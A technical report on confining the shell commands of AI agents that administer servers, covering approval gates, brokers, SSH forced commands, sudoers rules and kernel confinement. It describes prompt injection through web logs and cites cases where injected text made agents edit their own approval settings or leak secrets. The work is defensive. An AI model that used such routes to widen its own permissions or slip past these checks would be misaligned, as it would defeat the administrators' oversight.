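# Restricting the commands of tool-using AI agents at the host and at a broker

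## The points between an agent and a host where a command can be stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next choice. An agent with a tool that runs commands on servers can do much of a system administrator's routine work. It can also run commands that nobody responsible for the servers wanted, because material it reads, such as log files, tickets and web pages, can influence its next tool call.

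An administrator can restrict an agent's commands on the host, the machine where they run, or at a broker, a separate service between the agent and the host. The broker checks each request, holds the credentials for the hosts and forwards the requests it permits. Many agents also have an approval gate, a check inside the agent's own software that permits a command, refuses it or refers it to a person.

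### A web service on 40 hosts

An example agent looks after one web service, `shop`, on 40 Linux hosts. It needs three operations: show the status of the service, show the last N lines of its log (N from 1 to 500), and restart the service.

Because the job is fixed, the administrator can write down the permissions for `shop` before the agent starts. This is harder for general-purpose agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent with open-ended tasks has no fixed program to analyse, so its permissions have to follow from each new request. Its example is a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box until the user's next request changes the task.

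The list is also short enough to count. Each host has one status request, 500 possible log requests and one restart, which makes 502 requests per host and 20,080 across 40 hosts. Only the 40 restarts change anything. A tool that accepts any command string has no comparable limit on the number of possible requests. Each request on the list is a typed operation, which is a named action with checked parameters.

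### From model output to system call

Suppose the agent has such a free-form tool, and the model asks for a restart on host 17. The model's output is text, which the agent's software parses into a tool call:

```
tool:     run_command
host:     web17
command:  sudo systemctl restart shop
```

At this step the software has more context than any later component, because it still has the whole conversation, including the administrator's instruction, the log lines the model has read and any reason the model gave for the command. The model's stated reason is weak evidence, since the log lines that shaped the command may also have shaped the reason.

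**The approval gate** checks the tool call before anything leaves the agent's machine. It can compare the command with a list, or show it to a person who can judge, for example, whether a restart makes sense right now. Because the gate runs on the agent's machine, the agent may be able to change the gate's settings. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, that allowed injected text to make the agent edit its own settings file and add commands to the list that ran automatically.

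**The broker** receives the tool call over the network, still as separate fields. It has the tool name, the arguments, the target host and the identity of the agent that logged in to it, but usually none of the conversation. The agent cannot simply edit the broker's rules, because the broker runs on another machine. The broker connects to web17 over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, using its own key. Without a broker, the agent's machine opens that connection with a key of its own.

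**The SSH server** on the host receives the command as a string. *SSH Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) gives the client's "exec" request a single field for the command, with no division into program and arguments. It requires "normal precautions" against unauthorized commands but leaves the choice of precautions to the server. The server has the string, the account, the key and the client's network address. If a broker uses one key for all its agents, the server cannot tell one agent from another. A forced command is a server setting that can run one fixed program whatever string the client sends.

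**The login shell** normally comes next. According to the manual that OpenBSD publishes for the SSH server program, sshd, the server executes a non-interactive command through the user's shell with the `-c` option. A shell is an interpreter for a small programming language. It splits the string into words, removes quotation marks, fills in variables and file-name patterns, and starts as many programs as the text calls for. Here the result is a single argument vector, the program name and its arguments as separate items:

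```
["sudo", "systemctl", "restart", "shop"]
```

Checking a command string before the shell interprets it depends on predicting how the shell will do so. Checking the argument vector instead avoids this problem, unless the program that receives the vector starts another shell.

**sudo** runs a program with another account's rights, usually those of root, the administrator account. It has the argument vector, the name of the calling account and the host's privilege rules, which list the programs each account may run and as whom. It has no information about the agent or the task. If a rule matches, sudo starts `systemctl` as root.

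**The program**, `systemctl`, interprets "restart" as the action and "shop" as the service. It then sends a message to systemd, the service manager that has been running on the host since boot, and systemd stops and starts the service.

**The kernel** receives system calls, the requests programs make for anything they cannot do alone. The call that starts a program carries a file path, the argument vector and the environment variables. Later calls open files, connect to sockets and write bytes. The kernel also has the account of each process and any confinement on it, meaning kernel-enforced limits on the files, programs and network that the process can reach. Ordinary programs cannot bypass the kernel. But `systemctl` requests a restart by writing a few bytes to a local socket, and a kernel rule about that socket cannot allow a restart of `shop` while blocking a shutdown of the whole machine.

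Near the model, the purpose of a request is known but its effect must be inferred, while near the kernel the effect is known but the purpose must be inferred. Christodorescu and colleagues find the same difficulty in agents generally, where rules at too low a level become brittle and rules at too high a level may lack a reliable means of enforcement. Rules about clicks and keystrokes make no sense for browser agents, so a research system called ceLLMate applies its rules to the resulting web requests. In server administration, the typed operation and the argument vector seem to be the comparable middle ground, since both still show which service to restart and neither leaves shell text to interpret.

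### Deciding and enforcing

The component that judges a request can be separate from the one that can stop it. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first a policy decision point and the second a policy enforcement point. The decision point computes an access decision from the applicable policies, and the enforcement point enforces that decision when a request for a protected resource comes in.

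sudo does both jobs in one process. At an approval gate the decision point may be a person, with the gate's code holding the command until the answer comes. The two can also sit on different machines. A central service could keep the rules for all 40 hosts and answer yes or no, while a small program on each host refuses to run anything without a yes. The administrator then maintains one set of rules and every host still does its own refusing. The price is a dependency. When the central service is down, the program on the host must either refuse, perhaps in the middle of an outage when `shop` most needs a restart, or let requests through unchecked.

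Where a policy is enforced matters more than where the decision is made. According to NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a decision and enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its place in the flow of traffic. Everything past it is an "implicit trust zone", like the departure area of an airport, where staff treat everyone as screened because everyone came through the checkpoint. If the broker is the only enforcement point, that zone includes the SSH server, the shell and sudo on all 40 hosts. NIST advises keeping the zone small and moving the checks closer to the resource. That favours checks on the host, although the host lacks some of the information needed for a good decision, such as which agent made the request.

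### No route around the check

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection, three of which bear directly on where to put a restriction.

Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges its job requires. For the `shop` agent, those are the privileges to run the three listed operations. An account that can run any command as root on 40 hosts could also do the job, but any mistake in the agent would then take effect with root's powers.

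Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless it has been explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a mechanism that grants permission contains a mistake, it tends to refuse something legitimate, and someone complains. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let something through, which may never be noticed in normal use. This is a reason to prefer an allowlist, which permits only what it lists, over a denylist, which permits everything except what it lists.

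Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder extend it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery and maintenance. Even a strict broker does not meet this requirement if the agent's machine also has an old SSH key that still opens one of the 40 hosts, because the agent can use the key to bypass the broker's rules on that host. The principle also makes remembered approvals suspect. If a person approves a restart on Monday and the gate stores the answer, the gate will allow another restart on Tuesday without a new decision.

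Saltzer and Schroeder also note that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This requirement is difficult to meet with agents, because SSH can establish which key opened a connection but not who caused the model to write the command.

### The confused deputy

The trouble with sources is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had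 permission to write to the directory, and the billing data was lost.

Neither the compiler nor the operating system broke a rule. Hardy writes that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the operators who had installed it. It had no way to state which authority it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators added the new permission. Later writers call this kind of permission ambient authority. A program need only name an object and an operation, and the system allows the operation because of which program or account makes the request.

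Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious repairs. Checks on file names in the compiler would have to cover every sensitive file that anyone might later add. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file but has none for the billing file, and so cannot trick the compiler into writing to it.

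An agent with an SSH key is in the compiler's position. It has the administrator's authority over 40 hosts, and it reads text from people with no authority. The agent is harder to secure because a language model mixes everything it reads, whereas the compiler received the user's file name separately, so a programmer could attach the user's permission to it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that when data from several sources goes into a model, the only safe assumption today is that all of them influenced the output. Nobody can reliably mark one tool call as the administrator's and another as a stranger's. Giving the agent very little authority can still limit the harm from such a mix-up.

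A broker can itself become a confused deputy, since it holds keys for every host and acts on names that agents send. Before restarting a service, it has to check that the requesting agent is allowed to restart that service on that host, even if the broker's own key would allow the restart.

### Prompt injection and the threat model

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that causes the agent to act for the text's author. The `shop` agent is exposed to it because it needs to read the web server's access log. Such a log typically records the address each visitor requested and the browser name the visitor's software sent, and a visitor can put arbitrary text in either. Anyone who can open the website can therefore write text that the agent may later read among its 500 log lines.

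Christodorescu and colleagues think that training a model to separate instructions from data reliably would prevent many injections, but they doubt that it would prevent all of them. Users often want an agent to follow new instructions it finds along the way, as when it reads a tool's documentation and then uses the tool accordingly. An agent that obeys no instruction in its data can still take a wrong argument from that data, because the data still influences its actions. Existing training methods also don't guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data separate. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of the time. If an attacker could try 100 times, and each try independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

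A restriction is therefore best judged against the worst case, in which the attacker controls some of the text that the agent reads and can use it to choose the tool call repeatedly, including the tool name and every argument. The attacker has no credentials (no SSH key, broker login or host account) and has not broken into a host or the broker by other means.

The administrator has to make sure that only the broker holds the credentials, so that a command on the agent's machine can't reach them. If the agent has a shell on its own machine and its SSH key is in a file there, an injected command can read the key and send it elsewhere. Christodorescu and colleagues report this kind of leak from Devin, a coding agent whose shell and browser tools could send secrets from its environment to an attacker's server. This is one of 11 attacks they review, six of which, by their descriptions, involved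 more privilege than the task needed. They chose the cases for variety, so this count is weak evidence of how common the fault is.

With every rule in place, an attacker who steers the `shop` agent can still send any of the 20,080 permitted requests. The attacker could take the service down by sending 40 restarts in the same minute, each of which is legitimate on its own.

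## Forced commands that tie an SSH key to one program

Each of the 40 hosts can enforce the list of 502 permitted requests by itself, through a forced command. The SSH server starts a fixed program, the wrapper, which reads the string the client sends and determines what to run. The client is the broker, or the agent's own machine if there is no broker.

Administrators restricted SSH keys for unattended jobs long before AI agents existed. Backups are a typical case, since one machine has to log in to many others with nobody there to type a password. The backup program Cedar Backup normally runs as root, but its *Securing Password-less SSH Connections* describes a separate account on each machine for the network logins. An attacker who takes over the central machine then gets at most an unprivileged account on the others. The `shop` agent can likewise have a dedicated account, `shopagent`,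 on every host.

### Where to set the command

The most direct place is the account's `authorized_keys` file, which lists the public keys that can log in to the account, one per line. Options come before the key:

```
restrict,command="/usr/local/sbin/shop-wrapper",from="192.0.2.10" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... shop-agent
```

The `command` option names the program that sshd runs whenever a client logs in with this key. According to OpenBSD's sshd manual, sshd runs that program even if the client requests an interactive shell or a subsystem such as file transfer. The `from` option limits the addresses from which a client can use the key. If 192.0.2.10 is the broker's address, someone who steals the key also has to connect from there.

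The administrator can instead put `ForceCommand` in `sshd_config`, the server's own configuration file. *sshd_config(5)*, the manual for that file, recommends using it inside a `Match` block, which limits settings to certain accounts, groups or addresses:

```
Match User shopagent
    ForceCommand /usr/local/sbin/shop-wrapper
    AuthorizedKeysFile /etc/ssh/agent-keys/%u
    AuthenticationMethods publickey
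    DisableForwarding yes
    PermitTTY no
```

This `Match` block ties the whole account to the wrapper, whichever key the client uses. If two `Match` blocks both cover `shopagent` and both set `ForceCommand`, sshd uses the earlier one, so a forgotten block higher in the file can override this one. `sshd -T` with the `-C` option, an account name and a client address prints the settings that would apply.

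The command can also travel in an SSH certificate. A user certificate is a public key with some identity information and options, signed by a certification authority, which is a key that the hosts trust. The hosts then don't need a line for each agent's key. This command signs a one-day certificate for the account `shopagent`:

```
ssh-keygen -s ca_key -I shop-agent -n shopagent -V +1d \
    -O clear -O force-command=/usr/local/sbin/shop-wrapper agent_key.pub
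```

The expiry date is worth setting because a certificate without one is valid into "the distant future", according to the OpenSSH project's manual *ssh-keygen(1)* (2024). A broker can also issue a certificate for a single command, which the report covers later with the combined designs.

If `ForceCommand` in the server configuration and the `command` option of a key specify different programs, `ForceCommand` prevails. OpenBSD's *forcecommand.sh* (2023), a test script for OpenSSH, checks this with two programs, `true`, which always reports success, and `false`, which always reports failure. The script puts `false` in the key's option and `true` in the server configuration, then logs in and requests `false`. The test passes only if the login reports success, which means the server ran `true` from its own configuration.

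If a certificate and a line in `authorized_keys` both name a command, sshd accepts the certificate only if the two commands are identical, and otherwise the login fails. The test script has no case in which `ForceCommand` differs from a certificate's command. An administrator who uses both should name the same wrapper in each, so that it doesn't matter which takes precedence.

### A login from start to finish

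Suppose the agent needs the last 200 log lines from host 17, web17, and its client sends the string `log 200`.

1. The client proves that it holds the private key. sshd finds the matching public key in the key file for `shopagent` and reads the options on that line.
2. The client may request extras such as a terminal. The `restrict` option makes sshd refuse them.
3. The client sends `log 200` and requests its execution.
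4. sshd puts the string in an environment variable called `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND` and selects the forced command in its place.
5. sshd switches to the rights of `shopagent`, sets up the environment, moves to the account's home directory and starts the wrapper through the account's login shell.
6. The wrapper reads the variable and either refuses or starts one of the permitted programs, whose output goes back to the client.

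The login shell still runs, but it interprets only the command that the administrator wrote. The client's string is stored in a variable, which the shell doesn't use unless the administrator's command refers to it.

A forced command needs a working shell, so an administrator can't also set the account's login shell to `/bin/false`, another popular restriction. That setting stops ordinary logins, but a post on sanctum.geek.nz advises against relying on it because port forwarding still works.

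### What stays open without `restrict`

A forced command controls which program starts, but an SSH connection can do several things without starting a program. With port forwarding, the client has the server connect to another address and relay data between them, and the wrapper never runs. On web17, someone with the key could use this to reach the shop's database, even if the database accepts connections only from the web hosts.

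In agent forwarding, the "agent" is a program that holds SSH keys, not an AI agent, and forwarding lets programs on the host log in elsewhere with the client's keys. X11 forwarding carries the windows of graphical programs. A terminal makes programs on the host behave as though a person were at the keyboard, so some start accepting interactive commands. sshd may also run a script, `~/.ssh/rc` in the account's home directory, before it starts the requested program.

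The `restrict` option turns off all five. OpenBSD also promises to add any future restrictions to it, so a key marked `restrict` today will gain them when the administrator upgrades OpenSSH, while a key with a list of separate `no-` options will not. If a job needs one of the features, the administrator can add it back by name, as in `restrict,pty`.

`ForceCommand` and certificates need their own versions of this:

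| Setting | Applies to | Needs separate closing | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `command` in `authorized_keys` | One key on one account | Forwarding, terminals, `~/.ssh/rc` | `restrict` |
| `ForceCommand` in `sshd_config` | Every login that the `Match` line covers | Forwarding, terminals | `DisableForwarding yes`, `PermitTTY no` |
| `force-command` in a certificate | Every login with that certificate | Forwarding, terminals, `~/.ssh/rc` | `-O clear` when signing |

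How much this matters depends on who holds the key. If only the broker has it, an attacker who steers the agent can't request forwarding unless the broker offers it as a tool. If the agent's machine has the key and a shell, one injected command can request forwarding directly. In either case, the option doesn't interfere with the three `shop` operations, since none of them uses any of these features.

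### A wrapper for three operations

The wrapper turns the client's string into one of three typed operations. In pseudocode:

```
request = environment["SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND"], or "" if it is not set
words   = split request at every single space

if words == ["status"]:
    argv = ["/usr/bin/systemctl", "status", "shop",
            "--lines=0", "--no-pager"]

else if words == ["restart"]:
    argv = ["/usr/bin/sudo", "/usr/bin/systemctl", "restart", "shop"]

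else if length(words) == 2 and words[0] == "log"
        and words[1] has only the digits 0-9, at most 3 of them,
            and does not start with 0
        and 1 <= integer(words[1]) <= 500:
    n    = integer(words[1])
    argv = ["/usr/bin/journalctl", "--unit=shop",
            "--lines=" + decimal(n), "--no-pager"]

else:
    write "refused" and the escaped request to the system log
    exit with an error

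write "allowed" and the escaped request to the system log
replace this process with argv, environment = {PATH: "/usr/bin:/bin"}
```

The last line starts the program with a direct system call, without a shell. The restart works only if a sudo rule lets `shopagent` run that exact command, and the account also needs permission to read the log.

With the request `log 200`, the split gives `["log", "200"]`. The first two comparisons fail and the third succeeds, because 200 has three digits and lies between 1 and 500. The wrapper builds this argument vector and becomes `journalctl`:

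```
["/usr/bin/journalctl", "--unit=shop", "--lines=200", "--no-pager"]
```

The wrapper refuses the request `log 5000` because four digits is too many. It records the refusal and exits without starting another program. It does not reduce the number to 500, because a wrapper that repairs bad requests is harder to reason about than one that refuses them, and the agent can send a smaller number.

Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent send `restart;` followed by a second command. A shell would run both commands. The wrapper only splits the request at spaces, so it gets a list of more than one word, the first of which is `restart;`. This list matches no permitted request, so the wrapper rejects it. The wrapper needs no rule about semicolons because it treats them as ordinary characters, and no permitted request contains one.

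The wrapper also refuses `sudo systemctl restart shop`, the full command that the agent's free-form tool used to send, so the tool now has to send the single word `restart`. A client that requests an interactive shell sends no command, so the variable is empty and the wrapper refuses that request too.

Because the split is strict and leading zeros are not allowed, the wrapper accepts exactly 502 strings, one for each request on the list. The administrator can test them all, using a stand-in for the restart.

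Only the number from the client's text reaches the final command, and only after the wrapper has converted it to an integer and back. Friesel's *ssh-forcecommand* (2011) goes further and puts none of the client's text into the command. Its configuration file pairs each permitted word with a complete command. In its example, the word `home` starts a `tar` command that archives the home directories. Each key can have its own configuration file, and so its own set of commands.

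Under that scheme, the `shop` administrator might offer logs of 20, 100 and 500 lines as three separate words. This would shrink the list from 502 requests per host to five and remove the number check, the most intricate part of the wrapper. The agent would sometimes read more lines than it needs. That seems worthwhile for a job this small, but the scheme stops being practical once an operation has two or three arguments that vary.

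### How forced commands fail

A wrapper that checks the command string and then passes it to a shell, for example with `eval` or `sh -c`, can defeat its own check, because the check must again predict how the shell will read the text. Filters and shells disagree about this often enough that researchers have measured it. The wrapper can avoid the problem by passing an argument vector directly to the kernel, as in the pseudocode.

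Some administrators skip the wrapper and write a program's name followed by `$SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND` in the `command` option. This is too loose because the client can choose every argument of that program. With `systemctl` and enough rights, the client can stop any service or shut down the host. It can't use a semicolon to start a second program, though, because the usual Unix login shells split the variable into words and expand file-name patterns in it but don't treat a semicolon inside it as the end of a command.

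**Files that the account can edit.** By default, the key file is in the account's home directory, and OpenBSD recommends letting the account write to it. This suits people who manage their own keys, but it means that any program running in the `shopagent` account could delete the `command` option that restricts it. sshd checks the file's permissions at login, but refuses the file only if other accounts can write to it.

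None of the three `shop` operations writes to a file that the client chooses, but an operation added later might. *Restrict SSH*, the documentation of another forced-command script, warns in capital letters that a wrong rule may let a user overwrite the key file.

The administrator can prevent this by moving the key file out of the home directory, as the `AuthorizedKeysFile` line in the `Match` block does. Root should own the new file and its directory, the wrapper and its directory, and preferably the home directory too, since some shells read start-up files from there before running anything. Scripting languages add a similar hazard, so a Python wrapper should run in isolated mode (`python3 -I`). Otherwise, Python also looks for modules under the account's home directory.

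Some environment variables change how programs load their code, and *sshd_config(5)* warns that users could use them to bypass access restrictions. By default, sshd accepts only the terminal type from the client and ignores the environment settings in the account's files. These defaults should stay in place for this account, because the wrapper's fixed environment protects only the program it starts. The login shell and the wrapper itself run earlier, with whatever variables sshd passes to them.

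The `command` option restricts only the key it is set on. If a colleague adds a second key to the file without the option during an outage, that key allows unrestricted logins. sshd also reads a second file, `authorized_keys2`, by default, and sshd accepts passwords unless the administrator turns them off. If the hosts trust a certification authority, anyone with a certificate that names `shopagent` can also log in. These logins bypass the wrapper, so they violate Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation even though the wrapper itself has no fault.

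`ForceCommand` in a `Match User` block is the better protection here because it applies to the account however the client logs in. `AuthenticationMethods publickey` turns off password login for the account. Neither setting affects other accounts on the same host. Root is the most important of these, since OpenSSH lets root log in with a key by default. Setting `PermitRootLogin` to `no` prevents this, and `forced-commands-only` limits root to keys that have a `command` option. Firewall rules for the normal SSH port can also miss other SSH listeners. A post on Openwall (2026) describes one that systemd can open between a virtual machine and its host machine.

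A client-side check can't replace a forced command. cskwork's *ssh-llm-connect* (2026), a tool for coding agents, combines a guard that permits read-only commands with a hook in the agent's software, described as one that "the agent cannot bypass". Even if that claim holds, the hook checks only the calls that go through that software. Someone who copies the key to another machine avoids the hook but is still bound by the forced command, because the host enforces it.

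**A permitted program can do more than intended.** Many ordinary tools can start other programs. *Restrict SSH* lists an editor, a pager (a program that shows long text one screen at a time) and the manual viewer as examples, and points out that its restriction is useless if a permitted program can open a shell. On a terminal, `systemctl` and `journalctl` open a pager automatically, so the wrapper uses `--no-pager`. This behavior is also a second reason to refuse terminals. Either measure alone would probably be enough for these two programs.

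Smaller surprises are more common. `systemctl status` reports whether the service is running, but by default it also prints the ten most recent log lines, which may contain text written by a visitor to the website. An administrator who allowed a monitoring agent only the status operation, to keep such text away from it, would have failed without noticing. The `--lines=0` option removes the log lines. More generally, administrators can avoid such surprises by checking each permitted program's default behaviour in its manual and fixing every argument that the agent has no reason to choose.

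### An agent that creates virtual machines

*Scoped privileged-command key* (Agent Alpha, 2026) documents a use of forced commands with an AI agent in August 2026. It comes from a code server at a Ghanaian university, and its author is also an AI agent, a session of the coding tool Claude Code. The task was to set up a virtual machine on two hosts that run Proxmox, a system for managing virtual machines, without giving the agent general root access.

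The agent connects with a dedicated key whose forced command starts a wrapper. The wrapper permits only copying template 9000 to virtual machine 144, adding or enlarging its disks up to a limit, changing a few of its settings, starting it and showing its status, none of which deletes anything. An approval gate separately decides whether a given change should happen, and a command runs only if both the gate and the wrapper permit it. Adding another machine's number to the wrapper's list also needs review.

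The wrapper first refuses any request with a character outside a short permitted set. It then splits the request into words, compares them with the permitted forms one argument at a time, and starts the program from an array, without `eval`. Unlike the `shop` wrapper, it gives the program the client's own words after checking them, so the position of each word matters. According to the write-up, the common bug is miscounting the words, since an error of one place makes the wrapper check the wrong argument.

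The key's options are `no-port-forwarding`, `no-agent-forwarding`, `no-X11-forwarding` and `no-pty`. This list leaves out `no-user-rc`, so sshd would still run a `~/.ssh/rc` script if anything wrote one in that account. The `restrict` option would have prevented this. The omission is probably harmless on these hosts, but it shows how a list of separate options can miss restrictions that OpenSSH adds later.

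The write-up is modest evidence. It describes a working design but reports no request counts, attempted attacks or outside review, and the agent that built the wrapper also wrote the account. Its test procedure is still worth copying. Before anyone trusts the key, the tester sends requests that the wrapper must refuse: a deletion, a machine that isn't on the list, an oversized disk or wrong storage, and a request containing a shell character. The tester confirms that each one fails and appears in the log, and only then tries the permitted operations. If the permitted operations came first, as is usual, a wrapper that allows everything could look like a success.

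## Privilege rules and system confinement on the host

The wrapper and the programs it starts run as `shopagent`, except for those it starts through sudo. If the wrapper has a bug, or a permitted program can do more than the administrator expected, that account's rights determine how much harm follows.

### The account and its files

When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the process's account and groups against the file's owner, group and permission bits. A new account owns nothing outside its home directory, so it can change very little on the host. It can read much more, because Linux distributions leave many files readable by every account. The administrator should check that the configuration of `shop`, which may contain a database password, isn't one of them.

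The status operation normally needs no extra rights. To let `shopagent` read the log, the administrator can add it to the `systemd-journal` group, but members of that group can read the log of every service on the host, and only the wrapper limits `shopagent` to the log of `shop`. The restart needs root's rights, and file permissions can't grant those rights for this command alone.

Root or a separate deployment account should own both the service's program and its definition. When systemd restarts the service, it runs whatever program the definition names. If `shopagent` could overwrite that program, permission to restart the service would let it run any code with the service's rights.

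### How sudo matches a rule

This sudoers entry permits the restart:

```
shopagent ALL = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart shop
```

According to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, the manual for these rules, the basic pattern is "who where = (as_whom) what". When the wrapper calls sudo, sudo compares five things with the entry:

1. **User.** The calling account must be `shopagent`. An entry can also name a group.
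2. **Host.** `ALL` matches any host, so the administrator can install the same file on all 40.
3. **Target account.** The command may run as root and as nobody else. Without the part in parentheses, the target would be root anyway, unless someone has changed the default.
4. **Program.** The path must be `/usr/bin/systemctl`.
5. **Arguments.** sudo joins the arguments into one string and compares it with `restart shop`.

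`NOPASSWD` is needed because sudo normally asks callers for their own password, and here nobody is present to type one.

Sudo compares arguments literally, so it rejects `systemctl restart shop.service` even though that command would restart the same service. This causes no trouble here because the wrapper always builds the same argument vector.

If several entries match, sudo uses the last one, even if an earlier one is more specific. A narrow entry also doesn't cancel a broad one elsewhere, so if a colleague adds `shopagent` to a group that can run everything as root, the account can too. The administrator can check for this with `sudo -l -U shopagent`, which lists the commands the account may run.

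### Entries that permit too much

Small differences in the last part of the entry change its meaning considerably:

| Command in the entry | What `shopagent` can do as root |
|---|---|
| `/usr/bin/systemctl restart shop` | Restart `shop` |
| `/usr/bin/systemctl restart shop*` | Restart `shop` and any other service on the host |
| `/usr/bin/systemctl` | Use every `systemctl` action, including stopping services and shutting down the host |

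An entry that lists a program without arguments permits it to run with any arguments. To permit the program only without arguments, an administrator has to write `""` after its path.

The entry with the star is easier to get wrong. Someone might use the star to accept both `shop` and `shop.service`, but it also matches spaces. Because sudo compares all the arguments as one string, the caller can name more services after the first, and `systemctl` will restart them all. The Arch Linux manual gives a similar example, in which a rule for printing certain log files also lets the user print the host's password hashes by naming a second file.

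The manual recommends regular expressions instead, which sudo has supported in rules since version 1.9.10. With one of these, the administrator could permit the log operation without putting `shopagent` in the `systemd-journal` group:

```
shopagent ALL = (:systemd-journal) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/journalctl \
    ^--unit=shop --lines=([1-9][0-9]?|[1-4][0-9][0-9]|500) --no-pager$
```

The colon before the group name means that the command still runs as `shopagent`, but with that group's rights. The three alternatives in the expression cover 1 to 99, 100 to 499, and 500. The wrapper would have to call `journalctl` through `sudo -g systemd-journal`. sudo would then check the same limits again, so a mistake in the wrapper's number check alone could not expose a longer log or another service's log.

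**Subtracting commands from a broad grant** is worse than using a wildcard (`*`). A sudo entry can permit `ALL` commands and then exclude some programs, such as shells, with an exclamation mark. The manual calls these exclusions "advisory at best" because a user can copy an excluded program to a new name or start it from inside a permitted one. Denylists usually have this weakness. Exclusions can work on a narrow grant, though. One of the manual's examples lets a user change the password of any account except root, and uses a regular expression to limit the argument to a single account name.

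For anything complicated, the manual suggests handling the arguments in a script outside the sudoers file. The `shop` administrator could write a script owned by root, `/usr/local/sbin/restart-shop`, and permit it with `""` so that the caller can't pass arguments. The script could also apply conditions that sudoers can't express, such as refusing a second restart within ten minutes.

### NOEXEC, digests and INTERCEPT

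A sudoers rule restricts which programs sudo can start, but by default it doesn't restrict what those programs start. If a permitted editor running as root opens a shell, that shell also runs as root. Three sudo features partly address this problem.

`NOEXEC` prevents the permitted program from starting other programs. On Linux, sudo does this with a kernel filter on system calls. The tag probably wouldn't interfere with the `shop` restart, because systemd starts the service and `systemctl` only sends the request. Testing is still worthwhile, since `systemctl` sometimes starts small helper programs. `NOEXEC` doesn't stop a program that runs as root from overwriting files itself.

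A **digest** is a SHA-2 hash of the program file, written in the rule. sudo runs the program only if its hash matches. The manual uses one for a backup script in a directory that the operator can write to, but warns that a user who can write to the file itself may be able to replace it after the check and before it runs. A digest would add little for `systemctl`, which belongs to root, and after any update that changed the file, the restart would fail until someone updated the rule on all 40 hosts.

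With `INTERCEPT`, sudo checks every further command that the permitted program starts against the sudoers rules. This could help with an agent that needs a root shell, but it has gaps. One of its two methods replaces functions in a shared library, so it has no effect on programs that don't load that library. The other uses kernel tracing and covers those programs, but misses one of the system calls that can start a program. Neither method can restrict commands built into a shell or stop the shell from reading and writing files. The `shop` agent doesn't need a root shell, so it is better off without one.

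### Restricted shells

A restricted shell is an ordinary shell with some features turned off. In restricted mode, Bash refuses to change directory, change the `PATH` variable (the list of directories where it looks for programs) or replace itself with another program. According to GNU's Bash manual, this mode is only "one component" of a useful restricted environment, although it may look like a simpler alternative to the wrapper.

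Restricted mode applies only inside the shell's own process. If a permitted editor can start another shell, that shell has no restrictions. Scripts run unrestricted too, because restricted Bash turns off the restrictions in the shell it starts for them. The administrator therefore also has to set `PATH` to a directory with a few safe programs and check each of them for ways to start other programs.

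Restricted mode also doesn't check arguments, so if `systemctl` is an allowed program, the client can run it with any arguments the account's rights allow. And the shell still interprets the client's text as a program. This may be good enough for a person who might make mistakes, but the wrapper's list of 502 strings is a much stronger boundary against text that an attacker may have written.

### Confinement by the kernel

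The Linux kernel has several mechanisms that can refuse an operation even when the account's file permissions allow it. An administrator can combine them, since any one can refuse an operation that the others would allow.

**AppArmor and SELinux** enforce a system-wide policy that root loads and ordinary programs can't change. An AppArmor profile usually applies to the program at a given path. It lists the files the program may read, write or execute, the kinds of network connection it may open, and the capabilities (separate parts of root's power) it may use. SELinux gives every process and file a label, and its policy lists what processes with one label may do to files with another.

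An AppArmor profile for the `shop` wrapper could allow it to execute only `systemctl`, `journalctl` and `sudo`. For each of these, the profile must also specify whether the new program keeps the wrapper's profile, gets its own or runs without one. AppArmor doesn't restrict a program that runs without a profile, so that choice needs a good reason.

**Landlock** lets a process restrict itself without root's help. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes rules for directory trees, TCP and UDP ports, capabilities and namespaces (separate views of resources such as the network). The wrapper could use it before it starts `journalctl`:

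1. It creates a ruleset that names the kinds of access to control, such as reading, writing and executing files and opening TCP connections. The kernel will refuse all of these unless a rule permits them.
2. It adds rules that permit reading and executing under `/usr`, and reading the log directory and the few other files that `journalctl` needs.
3. It sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops the process from gaining rights by starting another program.
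4. It applies the ruleset to itself and then becomes `journalctl`.

If a bug in `journalctl` let it run other code, that code could read logs but couldn't open a file for writing or connect to another machine over TCP. A process can't remove a Landlock ruleset from itself, although it can add more.

The third step would break the restart, which needs sudo. sudo is one of the programs that the kernel runs with the rights of their owner, in this case root, no matter who starts them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, such programs are the most obvious example of a program gaining rights its parent didn't have. With the flag set, sudo doesn't get root's rights, so the wrapper should apply Landlock only to the status and log operations. The flag would also break the version of the log operation that uses sudo, so the administrator has to choose between that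 version and Landlock. Landlock seems better because it also limits what a bug in `journalctl` can do, but `shopagent` then has to stay in the `systemd-journal` group.

A privileged process can apply Landlock without the `no_new_privs` flag. Salaün warns that programs like sudo would then run with high privileges under restrictions they don't expect, which could turn them into confused deputies.

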